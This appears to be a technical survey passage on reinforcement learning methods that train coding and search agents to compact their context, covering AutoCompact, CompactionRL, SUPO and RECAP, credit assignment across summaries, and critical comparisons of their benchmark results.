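Wu and colleagues used a fixed rule to time summaries in ReSum because agents then often couldn't choose the timing well. AutoCompact, from October 2026, trains a coding agent to make that choice. The agent has an extra action, `compact()`, which it can use at any point, for example after finding the cause of a bug, when the searches that led there are no longer useful. The model then writes a summary, and the original task stays in the context unchanged.

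Zhang and colleagues found that their base model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the compaction action even when the prompt gave it rules for doing so. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model sometimes does, so they first had to show it examples. They let the model work on 379 programming tasks while a stronger model, GPT-5.5-Codex, reviewed every step, seeing only the history up to that point. The stronger model made corrections when the base model compacted at the wrong time, left out or misstated something in a summary, or ignored the summary afterwards. The harness carried out the corrected step instead of the original, so the rest of the run continued from the correction.

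This produced 1,052 runs for the model to imitate. About half of the supervision concerned the content of summaries, and the rest was split almost evenly between when to compact and what the agent did next. Zhang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each task. The reward depended only on whether the final code passed the tests, and it applied equally to the coding steps, the decision to compact, the summary and the work that followed.

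They compared the result with several alternatives on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-PolyBench Verified, which covers several programming languages. SelfCompact gives the model written criteria for when to compact, without training. SWE-Compressor trains a model to imitate runs to which its developers added compactions after the runs had finished. All the methods used the same base model and harness, and each score is an average over three runs.

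| Method | What triggers compaction | Context limit in tokens | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Nothing | 256,000 | 30.4% | 19.5% |
| Fixed compaction | Length | 16,000 | 28.8% | 18.6% |
| CompactionRL | Length | 16,000 | 32.7% | 19.8% |
| SelfCompact | Written criteria | 256,000 | 31.7% | 20.6% |
| SWE-Compressor | The model | 256,000 | 31.0% | 20.1% |
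| AutoCompact, imitation only | The model | 256,000 | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| AutoCompact, full training | The model | 256,000 | 39.6% | 24.5% |

AutoCompact has the best scores in the table, but this doesn't show that choosing when to compact works better than compacting at a fixed length, because CompactionRL had to compact at 16,000 tokens while AutoCompact had 256,000 available. Zhang and colleagues also tested AutoCompact with forced compaction at 16,000 tokens. It beat the base model at every spending limit they tried, but they don't report a comparison with CompactionRL under those conditions.

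The table also lacks a model trained with the same reinforcement learning but without compaction. Reinforcement learning accounted for 7.4 of the 9.2 points AutoCompact gained on SWE-bench Verified, and practice on programming tasks could have improved the model's coding even without compaction.

In another experiment, the fully trained model ran again, but its requests to compact were ignored, so it kept its full history. Being able to compact raised the share of tasks it solved by 19.9 percentage points with a limit of $0.10 per task, but by only 1.9 points with a limit of $4.00. Compaction makes each later step cheaper because the model has less text to process, which matters most when the budget is small. With a larger budget, most of AutoCompact's gain over the base model seems to come from better coding. The 1.9 points may slightly overstate compaction's benefit, because the model was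 trained in a setting where its compactions took effect.

Reinforcement learning changed how the model compacted its context. The model compacted on 44.3% of tasks after imitation training and on 58.5% after reinforcement learning. The share of summaries that left out the next step fell from 8.2% to 2.2%, according to a keyword search with some manual checks. In one example, the model trained only by imitation recorded an unresolved syntax error in its summary and then proposed to finish, and its code failed because of the error. After reinforcement learning, the model's summary for the same task included a proposal to check the finished changes first, and its code passed.

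None of the runs with the 256,000-token limit came close to filling the window, and the training runs were limited to 50 steps and 32,000 tokens. AutoCompact is therefore evidence that a tidier context can help on fairly short tasks, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can stay on course through a job the size of the billing job.

### Which released models have had this training

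At least three developers say they have trained released models to work across compactions. OpenAI says this about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.4. Cursor has described its method for Composer 1.5 and Composer 2.

The third is Z.ai, a Chinese company whose GLM-5.2 is an open model with 750 billion parameters. Li and colleagues, some of whom were interns there, report that CompactionRL is part of the reinforcement learning for GLM-5.2. In their published experiments, two smaller GLM models using compaction scored about five to seven points higher with this training than without it. They don't report this comparison for GLM-5.2.

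In both Composer and CompactionRL, a token count triggers compaction, so neither is an example of a released model that has learned to choose when to compact. GLM-5.2 is the easiest of these models for outsiders to study because it is open. Researchers can run it in their own harness, turn compaction on and off, and read its summaries.

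## How the final reward is shared across a compaction

When an agent finishes the billing job, the tests produce a single pass or fail. Training has to use that result to judge everything the model wrote along the way. The larger of the two models that Li and colleagues trained with CompactionRL averaged about 40,000 tokens per rollout. In the billing job, a few tokens in the first summary, such as a line about time zones, might have kept the agent from breaking the invoices many steps later. Deciding how much credit each choice deserves for the result is called credit assignment.

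Compaction makes credit assignment harder. A summary affects the outcome only through what the agent does after reading it, so a good summary can come before a failure it didn't cause. Training also processes each segment as a separate text, which makes it easy to give a segment too much influence because it is short, or to treat an early segment as if the result came right after it.

Training assigns credit by weighting each token in the update by its advantage, an estimate of how much better the rollout turned out than expected at the point where the model wrote that token. In the simple update described earlier, the advantage is $R - b$ for every token in the rollout.

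### The same credit for every segment

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method of this simple kind. The model attempts each task $G$ times, and attempt $j$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A^{\,j} = \frac{R^{\,j} - \mathrm{mean}(R^1,\dots,R^G)}{\mathrm{std}(R^1,\dots,R^G)}.$$

In the earlier example, where three of eight attempts passed, dividing the weights of +0.625 and −0.375 by the standard deviation of 0.484 gives an advantage of +1.29 for each success and −0.77 for each failure. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, their rewards are identical, so the model learns nothing from the task.

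Lu and colleagues use this formula in SUPO and give every token in every segment the same advantage. If the tests pass, a token in the first summary and a token in the last command both get +1.29. This fits their gradient proof, where one final reward multiplies every part's contribution.

They also tested a version that counted each window of a rollout as a separate attempt. Suppose the three successful attempts fill two windows each and the five failures fill four each. The success rate by window is then 6 in 26, or 0.23, so the baseline depends on how long the failures took. On BrowseComp-Plus, comparing whole rollouts led to 53.0% accuracy and comparing windows led to 49.0%. On CodeGym, a set of synthetic problems that an agent solves by calling supplied functions, the figures were 47.7% and 42.1%. The test sets held only 100 and 128 problems, so these gaps amount to about four and seven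 problems, but both favor whole rollouts.

Equal credit is noisy, and the noise gets worse as rollouts grow longer and more choices share one result. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reduces this noise using the model's own summaries. Each summary cites, by number, the earlier turns that held important evidence, and training increases the advantage of the cited turns in successful rollouts.

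A model could cite everything, so Yin and colleagues check the citations against the other attempts at the same task. A turn gets the largest boost if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite something similar. If both successful and failed attempts do, the turn gets no boost. If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones do, training can increase the turn's penalty instead. Summaries in successful attempts always count as cited.

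On BrowseComp-Plus, this beat the strongest alternative by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter model, or about seven and five of the 83 test questions. For search tasks, the researchers could match turns by checking whether two searches returned much the same documents. Matching steps across coding attempts would probably be harder, because two agents rarely make the same edit to files in the same state. *ECHO* (2026) describes a related method without a free-form summary. The agent rebuilds its context from its last three turns and up to eight earlier ones that it selects, and training uses the same selection to decide which turns get credit.

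### Estimating progress with a critic

CompactionRL uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which estimates the expected outcome with a critic. The critic is a second model that learns to predict the final reward from what is currently in the agent's context window. Its estimates can change during a rollout, so different tokens can get different credit.

Suppose the critic puts the chance of finishing the billing job at 40% before the agent runs a certain test, and at 55% once the output reveals the trouble with time zones. The increase of 0.15 counts in favor of running that test, even if the attempt later fails for another reason. In general, the change at token $t$ is

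$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the context, $V$ is the critic's estimate and $r_t$ is the reward, which is zero until the end. The discount factor $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less, but Li and colleagues set it to 1. The advantage then adds up the changes from token $t$ to the last token, $T$:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}.$$

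This is called generalized advantage estimation. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later changes get in the sum. At $\lambda = 0$ only the immediate change counts, so the credit depends entirely on the critic. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate estimates cancel and leave $R - V(x_t)$, which depends more on the actual result and is noisier. Values in between balance the critic's mistakes against this noise.

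Li and colleagues chose PPO partly because its critic makes one attempt per task enough to compute advantages. GRPO cannot compute them until the slowest attempt in the group has finished, and rollouts that compact more often take longer. The model keeps changing during the wait, so the finished attempts come from an increasingly outdated version of it.

This method requires training a second large model, the critic. The critic started as a copy of the agent's model, was trained for 50 steps before reinforcement learning began, and then received two updates for every update to the agent. Even so, a training run took 23 hours, compared with 25 for the paper's version of SUPO on a similar number of rollouts.

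### Weighting long and short segments

A training program has to combine the terms for individual tokens into one loss, the quantity that an update is meant to reduce. Suppose a rollout has one compaction, and the model writes 20,000 tokens of work, an 800-token summary, and then another 10,000 tokens of work.

One way to combine these is to average within each segment and then across segments. With $K$ segments, where segment $s$ has $n_s$ tokens, each token in it has a weight of

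$$\frac{1}{K n_s}.$$

A token in the first segment then has a weight of 1/60,000 and a token in the summary has a weight of 1/2,400, 25 times as much. The summary makes up 2.6% of the tokens but accounts for a third of the loss. This method also gives more weight to rollouts that compact often. A rollout with three compactions has seven segments, so it counts seven times as much as one that finishes in a single window, even if both have the same reward.

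CompactionRL instead averages over all the trained tokens in a batch. If $\mathcal M$ is the set of those tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal L = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{(s,i)\in\mathcal M} \min\!\left(\rho_{s,i}\hat A_{s,i},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{s,i},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_{s,i}\right).$$

Here $\rho_{s,i}$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. The clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1 in a single round of updates. Every token now has weight $1/|\mathcal M|$, whichever segment it came from.

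Shao and colleagues object that this gives summaries too little influence. If summaries make up a tenth of the tokens, they get a tenth of the training signal, although a bad one can spoil everything that follows. FoldAct therefore computes a separate loss for summaries. It also gives them their own small reward of +0.2 if the agent used the summary and succeeded, and −0.2 if it summarized before it had found any information. However, with token averaging, each of the summary's 800 tokens still gets as strong an update as a token of work with the same advantage, so a small share of the total does not mean that the model is slow to learn to summarize.

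Token averaging has another bias, which *Balanced Aggregation* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) worked out for GRPO. In the example with three successes and five failures, the positive and negative advantages balance, because 3 × 1.29 equals 5 × 0.77 apart from rounding. If the failed attempts are twice as long on average, token averaging gives the penalties twice the total weight of the rewards. This could easily happen with agents, since a failing agent often keeps trying until it reaches a limit.

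Zeng and colleagues compared averaging by token with averaging by answer on mathematics problems with single, unbroken answers. Token averaging usually reached the higher peak with one model, while averaging by answer held up better at the end of training with the other. Their own method averages tokens separately within the successes and the failures, then weights each group by its number of attempts. Nobody seems to have tested it on compacted rollouts. CompactionRL's critic gives different tokens different advantages, so the exact balance between the two groups doesn't carry over, but long failures would still contribute more terms to its loss.

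### Discounting by distance from the end

CompactionRL's second correction concerns when the reward arrives. If a program computes advantages separately for each segment, it has to put the final reward at the end of every segment. The agent then appears to have finished the job at the end of the first segment, although in the example it still had 10,800 tokens to write.

Li and colleagues multiply each segment's local estimate by a factor that depends on how much of the rollout was still to come:

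$$\hat A_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\, A^{\text{local}}_{s,i}.$$

$N_{>s}$ is the number of trained tokens in all later segments. The local estimate already discounts the reward by $(\gamma\lambda)^{n_s-i}$ for the distance from token $i$ to the end of its segment. Multiplying this by $(\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}$ gives $(\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}+n_s-i}$, the discount for the token's distance from the end of the whole rollout.

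Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $1 - 1/(1.5\,l)$, where $l$ is the "response length". If this means the total number of trained tokens in the rollout, which is 30,800 in the example, $\lambda$ is about 0.99998. With $\gamma = 1$, the factors are as follows.

| Segment | Trained tokens | Tokens still to come | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stretch of work | 20,000 | 10,800 | 0.79 |
| Summary | 800 | 10,000 | 0.81 |
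| Second stretch of work | 10,000 | 0 | 1 |

If $l$ were the length of each segment rather than the total length, the summary's factor would be about 0.0002, and the outcome would have almost no effect on how the model is trained to write the summary. Training on summaries did have an effect in these experiments, so the total length is the more plausible reading. Under that reading, $\lambda$ moves closer to 1 as the rollout grows, so the factor never falls below about 0.51.

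Li and colleagues call the correction an approximation. An exact calculation would work backwards from the last segment to the first, so the program could no longer process the segments in parallel. The correction gets the discount on the final reward right, but it also shrinks the critic's estimates of progress within a segment, which the exact calculation would not change. Since the correction applies the same factor to every token in a segment, it changes how strongly the model learns from that segment but not which of its tokens get the most credit.

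The exact calculation would also compare the critic's estimates just before and just after a compaction. If the critic estimated a 55% chance of success with the old window and 45% with only the summary, the calculation would penalize the summary directly for the drop of 0.10. CompactionRL doesn't use this comparison, because each segment's estimate ends with the final reward.

### Testing the two corrections

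Li and colleagues removed each correction in turn and retrained the larger of their two models, GLM-4.5-Air. They also trained it with their own version of SUPO. All the agents ran with compaction, and the scores are averages over three evaluation runs.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified, 200 tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| SUPO | 61.8% | 21.3% |
| CompactionRL without token-level loss | 60.0% | 21.3% |
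| CompactionRL without the cross-segment factor | 63.0% | 22.5% |
| CompactionRL | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Reinforcement learning added almost nothing without the token-level loss. This is good evidence against averaging by segment, but token-level loss isn't the only alternative. Averaging over each whole rollout would also stop short segments and frequent compactions from gaining extra weight.

The score on SWE-bench Verified was 3.4 points higher with the cross-segment factor, or about seven tasks in 200. This is a surprisingly large effect for a factor that stays between 0.51 and 1. The researchers repeated the full training with two random seeds and saw similar results, but report no repeats of the reduced versions, so some of the difference could be chance.

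SUPO already averages over tokens, so CompactionRL's token-level loss can't explain why it beat SUPO. Without the cross-segment factor, CompactionRL still has a critic but beat SUPO by only 1.2 points on each benchmark, which is within the usual variation between evaluation runs. On these figures, the critic helped little until the researchers added the factor to correct for distance.

### Judging a summary by the behavior that follows

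Even with both corrections, a summary's credit depends on whether the whole task succeeds. RECAP (Jiang et al., November 2026) adds a more direct test, based on the assumption that a good summary leaves the agent behaving as it would have with everything in its window just before the compaction.

Suppose the agent returns to the date code in the billing job after a compaction. With the full history, which records how the obvious fix broke the invoices, it would try that fix with a probability of 10% and do something else with a probability of 90%. With a summary that omits the warning, the probabilities are 80% and 20%. RECAP measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions $p$ and $q$:

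$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Here it is 0.8 log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.9), or 1.36. If a better summary lowered the probability of the obvious fix from 80% to 15%, the divergence would be 0.01.

RECAP makes this comparison at every token the agent writes between one compaction and the next. Let $m$ be the summary, $h$ the old context, $\tilde h$ the compacted one, and $s_j$ everything the agent has written and seen since the compaction when it writes token $j$. The summary's distortion is

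$$D(m) = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde h, s_j)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h, s_j)\big)\Big],$$

and training tries to maximize

$$J = \mathbb E[R] + w\,\mathbb E[-D(m)],$$

where the weight $w$ sets how much preserving behavior matters compared with finishing the task. Training treats the probabilities under the full history as fixed. The agent's behavior after a compaction therefore moves toward its full-history behavior, and never the other way round.

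The distortion depends on the model twice, because the model writes the summary and then acts on it. By the product rule, the gradient splits in two:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[-D(m)] = \mathbb E\big[-D(m)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(m\mid h)\big] + \mathbb E\big[-\nabla_\theta D(m)\big].$$

The first term is an ordinary policy gradient for the summary with $-D(m)$ as the reward, so it raises the probability of summaries that change the agent's behavior less. To reduce noise, Jiang and colleagues subtract the average reward for the same compaction in other attempts at the task.

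The second term trains the actions that follow. It is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own behavior in a better-informed state. Each token gets an extra advantage of

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_j\mid h, s_j)}{\pi_\theta(a_j\mid\tilde h, s_j)}.$$

If the agent tries the obvious fix, this is log(0.1/0.8), or −2.08, so the fix becomes less likely. If the agent does something else, the value is log(0.9/0.2), or +1.50. This is also an approximation, since it ignores how changing one action alters the situations the agent meets later.

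None of this needs extra rollouts. The program takes the text the agent has already written and computes how probable each token would have been under the old context. Jiang and colleagues report that training takes about as long as with GRPO alone.

A year earlier, FoldAct had used a similar term for the later actions, but without the reward for summaries. Without this term, the model began to produce large amounts of repetitive text after step 50, and training collapsed at step 173. The term raised exact-match accuracy from 26.7% to 29.5% on one set of questions but didn't improve it on another, where accuracy was 29.0% with the term and 29.2% without it. FoldAct's version of the term also made each training step nearly ten times slower.

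Jiang and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with a 32,000-token context window, to test the two parts of RECAP separately. All four versions also learned from the task result through GRPO.

| Added to the task reward | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| Reward for the summary | 56.7% | 47.9% |
| Self-distillation for later actions | 60.3% | 47.1% |
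| Both | 62.8% | 51.1% |

Neither the reward for summaries nor self-distillation did much alone, and the reward lowered accuracy on the research questions. Together they added 4.6 and 4.3 points, much more than the sum of their separate effects. A plausible reason is that the reward improves the summary while self-distillation teaches the agent to act on it, and neither helps much without the other.

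However, the gain on coding was sensitive to the weight. It appeared with $w$ at 0.03, which Jiang and colleagues had chosen on separate validation problems, where it beat 1.0 by one problem in 100. At 0.1 and 0.3 the scores were 46.3% and 46.5%, no better than with the task reward alone, and at 1.0 the score was 49.8%. A steady effect of $w$ would not produce this pattern, so differences between training runs may account for some of it.

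The published pseudocode divides the extra advantage of each later token by the number of tokens in that stretch. For a stretch of 5,000 tokens and a weight of 0.03, the −2.08 above shrinks to about −0.00001, while task advantages are around 1. If the actual training code does the same, self-distillation probably had little effect on its own.

### When the full history is a poor teacher

RECAP relies on the model behaving better with its full history than with a summary. Qwen3.5-4B did so before training, answering 49.2% of the research questions with a 128,000-token window and 40.7% with compaction at 32,000 tokens. But in the search study by Xia, Wang and colleagues, GLM-4.7 often gave up early with its history intact and did better with compaction. With GLM-4.7, RECAP would favor summaries that left the agent as likely to give up as it was before compaction, and self-distillation would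 also push its later actions toward giving up.

A coding agent's history can mislead it too. The window in the billing job might hold ten reports of a date test failing and only one, the latest, of it passing. If the old reports lead the agent to keep working on a bug it has already fixed, a summary that records the pass would score badly for changing that behavior. The full history may also have been a worse guide than a summary for CompactionRL's trained model, which scored 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified with compaction but 61.8% with an unbroken window of 160,000 tokens. This is weak evidence, because the model had never trained on windows longer than 80,000 tokens and compaction let it use more tokens in total.

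The distortion measure also misses information that the model had but did not use. If the warning about time zones is buried among 170,000 tokens and the agent would have overlooked it, a summary without the warning gets a perfect score because the agent's behavior doesn't change. The measurement also stops at the next compaction, so keeping a fact that matters only after that does not improve the summary's score. If the first summary drops the warning, the second can score perfectly without it, because the history before the second compaction no longer contains it.

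The task reward discourages all of these errors, because an agent that gives up or repeats a bad fix tends to fail. Its effect depends on the weight and on how often the agent succeeds, since GRPO gets no signal from a task when every attempt fails. Before using an objective like RECAP's, a developer could run the untrained model on the same tasks with and without compaction. If the model does better with compaction, as GLM-4.7 did, training it to preserve its full-history behavior would push it toward the weaker performance.

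## How much the training adds to compaction alone

Testing an untrained model with and without compaction shows how much compaction helps on its own. Measuring what training adds requires at least two more tests of the same model after reinforcement learning, one with compaction and one without. Li and colleagues ran all four tests on two models, then compared the results with those from compaction-aware training.

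### The CompactionRL experiment

The smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, has 30 billion parameters and worked in a window of 64,000 tokens. GLM-4.5-Air has 106 billion and worked in a window of 80,000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a rollout ended when the window was full. In CompactionRL, it could continue through up to three compactions. The researchers also trained a version that compacted its rollouts but left the summary tokens out of the update, so it practised working from summaries without direct training in how to write them.

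| Training | Compaction in testing | Flash, SWE-bench Verified | Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Air, SWE-bench Verified | Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 47.3% | 14.6% | 57.8% | 18.0% |
| None | On | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary | Off | 52.5% | 16.9% | 58.3% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary | On | 48.2% | 12.4% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| With compaction, summaries left out | On | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
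| CompactionRL | On | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Each figure is an average over three evaluation runs. The SWE-bench tests used a random sample of 200 of the 500 tasks, so one percentage point is two tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so one task is slightly more than one percentage point.

Switching compaction on for the untrained models raised three of the four scores by 2.0 to 3.3 points and lowered the fourth by 1.1. Training with CompactionRL then added between 4.9 and 6.7 points. Some of that gain could come from practice at programming, which ordinary reinforcement learning also provides. With compaction on for both, the models trained with CompactionRL scored higher than the ordinarily trained ones by 7.8 points on both benchmarks for Flash, and by 3.9 and 2.6 points for Air.

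The 7.8 points overstate the benefit, though, because after ordinary training Flash scored higher with compaction off than on, and a developer who noticed this would leave it off. It is more useful to compare CompactionRL with the best score in the first four rows of each column. It beat that score by 3.5 and 3.3 points for Flash, and by 3.9 and 2.6 for Air. These gains are modest, but they appear with both models on both benchmarks.

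The version that left summaries out of the update helps separate the effect of practice with compacted rollouts from the effect of training the summaries. On SWE-bench, practice alone put Flash 6.3 points above the ordinarily trained model with compaction, and training the summaries added only 1.5 more. For Air, the two steps added 2.0 and 1.9 points. On Terminal-Bench, practice alone added nothing for Flash and lowered Air's score by 1.9 points, while training the summaries added 7.8 points for Flash and 4.5 for Air. Terminal-Bench tasks may depend more on details recorded only in the conversation, such as a command's output, but the experiment doesn't test this.

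Li and colleagues also ran the fully trained Air model on SWE-bench with compaction off, and it scored 59.1%. Training had therefore improved its score by 1.3 points with compaction off and by 6.6 with it on. Without compaction, the longest runs are cut off at 80,000 tokens, which may hide some improvement in coding, but most of the gain on this benchmark appeared only when the model could compact. The trained model made fewer tool calls and compacted less often than the untrained one, so longer runs don't seem to explain the gain.

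### When ordinary training and compaction interact

If ordinary training and compaction helped independently, their benefits would simply add up. The interaction measures how far the scores depart from this. With $S$ for the success rate, it is

$$I = (S_{\text{trained, on}} - S_{\text{trained, off}}) - (S_{\text{untrained, on}} - S_{\text{untrained, off}}).$$

On SWE-bench, compaction raised the Flash model's score by 3.2 points before ordinary training but lowered it by 4.3 points afterwards, an interaction of −7.5 points. For Air, compaction added 2.0 points before training and 4.2 afterwards, an interaction of +2.2. On Terminal-Bench, the interaction was −3.4 points for Flash and +0.1 for Air.

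The negative figure for Flash means that ordinary training improved its work within a single window but worsened its work across windows. Training raised its SWE-bench score from 47.3% to 52.5% with compaction off, but lowered it from 50.5% to 48.2% with compaction on. The model may have learned habits that rely on an unbroken history, such as looking back at a file it read earlier instead of reopening it. It may also have become worse at writing summaries, since its training didn't require any.

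Compaction can harm runs that would otherwise have finished. In Flash's window, compaction starts at about 54,000 tokens, so the agent has to finish a 60,000-token run from a summary, even though the whole run would have fit in the window. If the summary is misleading, the agent may fail.

Air's positive figure means that the benefits of ordinary training carried over to compacted runs and may have grown. Training improved its SWE-bench score by only 0.5 points with compaction off but by 2.7 with it on, possibly because the trained model made better use of the extra room that compaction provides.

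These figures are uncertain. The standard deviation between evaluation runs was up to 2.7 points on SWE-bench and 3.7 on Terminal-Bench. If this were the only source of noise, the standard error of the interaction on SWE-bench would be about 2.3 points for Flash and 1.8 for Air. Flash's −7.5 would then be more than three standard errors from zero, but Air's +2.2 would be only slightly more than one and could easily be chance. The real uncertainty is larger, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise and repeating the ordinary training might have produced a somewhat different model.

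Air's larger size may not explain why it adapted to compaction without special training. It also had a larger window, and before reinforcement learning it had learned to imitate runs by a stronger model, GLM-4.7. Either could have made its skills carry over better. A model's ability may also affect whether context management helps at all. *ACM* (2026), a study of context management for long tasks, reports a case study with a 4-billion-parameter model in which context management had a measurable effect only once the underlying model was strong enough to sustain long runs. That fits the untrained Flash model's results on Terminal-Bench, where it solved about one task in seven and extra windows did not help.

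ReSum provides a larger set of comparisons. Wu and colleagues trained web-search agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, tested each on three sets of research questions, and reported the same four conditions for all nine combinations. The interaction ranges from −5.6 to +5.8 points and averages −0.1, with four positive values, four negative ones and one zero. It doesn't increase steadily with model size. The 30-billion-parameter agent has the highest value, but its other two are negative.

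In Wu and colleagues' tests, ordinary reinforcement learning raised scores by an average of 2.2 points without summaries and 2.0 points with them. These figures give little support to their conclusion that the benefits failed to transfer to runs with summaries. A separate model wrote the summaries in ReSum, so training the agent could not make them worse. That may be why none of these agents lost as much as Flash did on SWE-bench.

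Agents trained with summaries still scored 2.4 points higher on average than ordinarily trained agents running with summaries, though their training took about one and a half times as long. They scored 4.4 points higher on average than untrained agents using the same summarizer, well short of the further 8.2% reported in the paper's abstract.

### Results from other groups

Several groups have measured how much a coding agent with compaction improves on SWE-bench Verified when its reinforcement learning also includes compaction. The scores in the table, all measured with compaction on, include those from Li and colleagues' version of SUPO and the AutoCompact researchers' run of CompactionRL.

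| Experiment | Model | Method | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Seed-OSS-36B | SUPO | 46.8% | 55.0% | 8.2 |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | CompactionRL | 59.8% | 66.4% | 6.6 |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-4.7-Flash | CompactionRL | 50.5% | 56.0% | 5.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | RECAP | 45.8% | 51.1% | 5.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | CompactionRL | 28.8% | 32.7% | 3.9 |
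| Li and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | SUPO | 59.8% | 61.8% | 2.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | Task reward only | 45.8% | 46.8% | 1.0 |

Training improved on compaction alone in every comparison, but the gains were larger when a method's own developers tested it. SUPO gained 8.2 points in its developers' experiment and 2.0 in Li and colleagues' version. Jiang and colleagues' baseline, a task-reward method that follows the same approach as SUPO, gained only 1.0. CompactionRL's gain fell from around six points to 3.9 when another group used it, and that group found a gain of only 1.2 points on SWE-PolyBench Verified.

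The models, windows and training tasks differed, so these are not exact replications. For example, AutoCompact triggered compaction at 16,000 tokens, a fifth of Air's window. Researchers also tend to put more work into tuning their own method than into tuning its rivals. A developer who adopts one of these methods can reasonably expect a gain closer to the lower figures at first.

Neither Lu and colleagues nor the AutoCompact researchers tested a model that was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and then run with compaction. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training in one window of 32,000 tokens raised the SWE-bench score by 4.4 points, while SUPO raised it by 8.2. But the SUPO model could use ten windows in both training and testing. Because they didn't test the ordinarily trained model with ten windows, we can't tell how much of the extra 3.8 points came from the additional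 windows and how much from learning to use summaries.

An agent may benefit from the training without learning to write its own summaries. *SumOne* trained search and coding agents by reinforcement learning with a small, separate summarizer. On one set of research questions, the resulting agent scored 0.55, compared with 0.57 for an agent trained with its own summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, the separate summarizer gave the best result of the methods compared, 0.68, and lowered the average cost of a run by a quarter. This fits the results for Flash on SWE-bench, where practice in working from summaries mattered more than training the model to write them.

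Better summarizing methods may also help the strongest models less. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested frontier agents on long tasks and found no compaction strategy that consistently beat the default of letting the model summarize its own history. Even saving the complete history to a file first did not reliably help. The paper compared strategies applied at the time of use, so its results don't rule out gains from training.

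### Trained compaction or a longer window

A developer with enough memory and computing power could train the model in a longer window instead. Three groups have compared ordinary reinforcement learning in one long window with compaction-aware training in several short ones, and tested each model in the setting it was trained for.

| Experiment | Task | Long window | Compacted windows | Score with long window | Score with compaction |
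|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 160,000 | 4 × 80,000 | 64.0% | 66.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 160,000 | 4 × 80,000 | 22.1% | 26.2% |
| Lu and colleagues | CodeGym | 32,000 | 8 × 4,000 | 44.5% | 47.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues | BrowseComp-Plus | 128,000 | 4 × 32,000 | 63.8% | 62.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 128,000 | 4 × 32,000 | 55.5% | 51.1% |

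Trained compaction won all three comparisons by Li and Lu and their colleagues, but lost both of those by Jiang and colleagues. The long window's 1.0-point lead on BrowseComp-Plus is well within the noise, because scores varied by three or four points between runs. Its 4.4-point lead on SWE-bench is much more reliable, because this test used all 500 tasks and scores varied by only about a point.

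Part of the disagreement comes from the amount of text each agent could use. With compaction, Air had four windows of 80,000 tokens, twice the total of a single 160,000-token window. When Li and colleagues limited the trained model to one compaction, which made the totals about equal, it scored 65.3% on SWE-bench, and its lead over the long-window model shrank from 2.4 points to 1.3, or about three tasks in 200. In the other two experiments, the totals were already equal.

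The models also differed in how much compaction affected their scores before any training. Untrained, Air scored 59.8% on SWE-bench with compaction and 59.5% in the long window, so replacing its history with summaries did not lower its score. Nor did compaction hurt the model that Lu and colleagues used on CodeGym, which scored 32.8% with it and 32.0% without. But it lowered the untrained score of the 4-billion-parameter model in the RECAP experiment by 8.5 points on the research questions and 4.0 points on the coding tasks. In these experiments, trained compaction beat the longer window only for models whose scores had not dropped with compaction before training.

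CodeGym problems are unusually easy to summarize. In one, the agent compares pairs of students' heights and counts the pairs that meet a condition. To continue after compaction, it needs little more than the list of heights, the current count and the next pair to compare. A summary of the billing job would need much more, such as which tables have moved, which tests fail and why certain fixes don't work.

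Compaction also affects search and coding tasks differently. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tested twelve models as summarizers, with compaction a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through a task. As compaction came later, average performance fell from 52.9% to 42.6% to 34.6% on search tasks, but rose from 64.0% to 72.7% to 86.1% on coding tasks. A likely reason is that a coding agent's finished work is already in the files, so it has little left to do after a late compaction. A search agent's findings may exist only in its context, so a late compaction can lose more of them.

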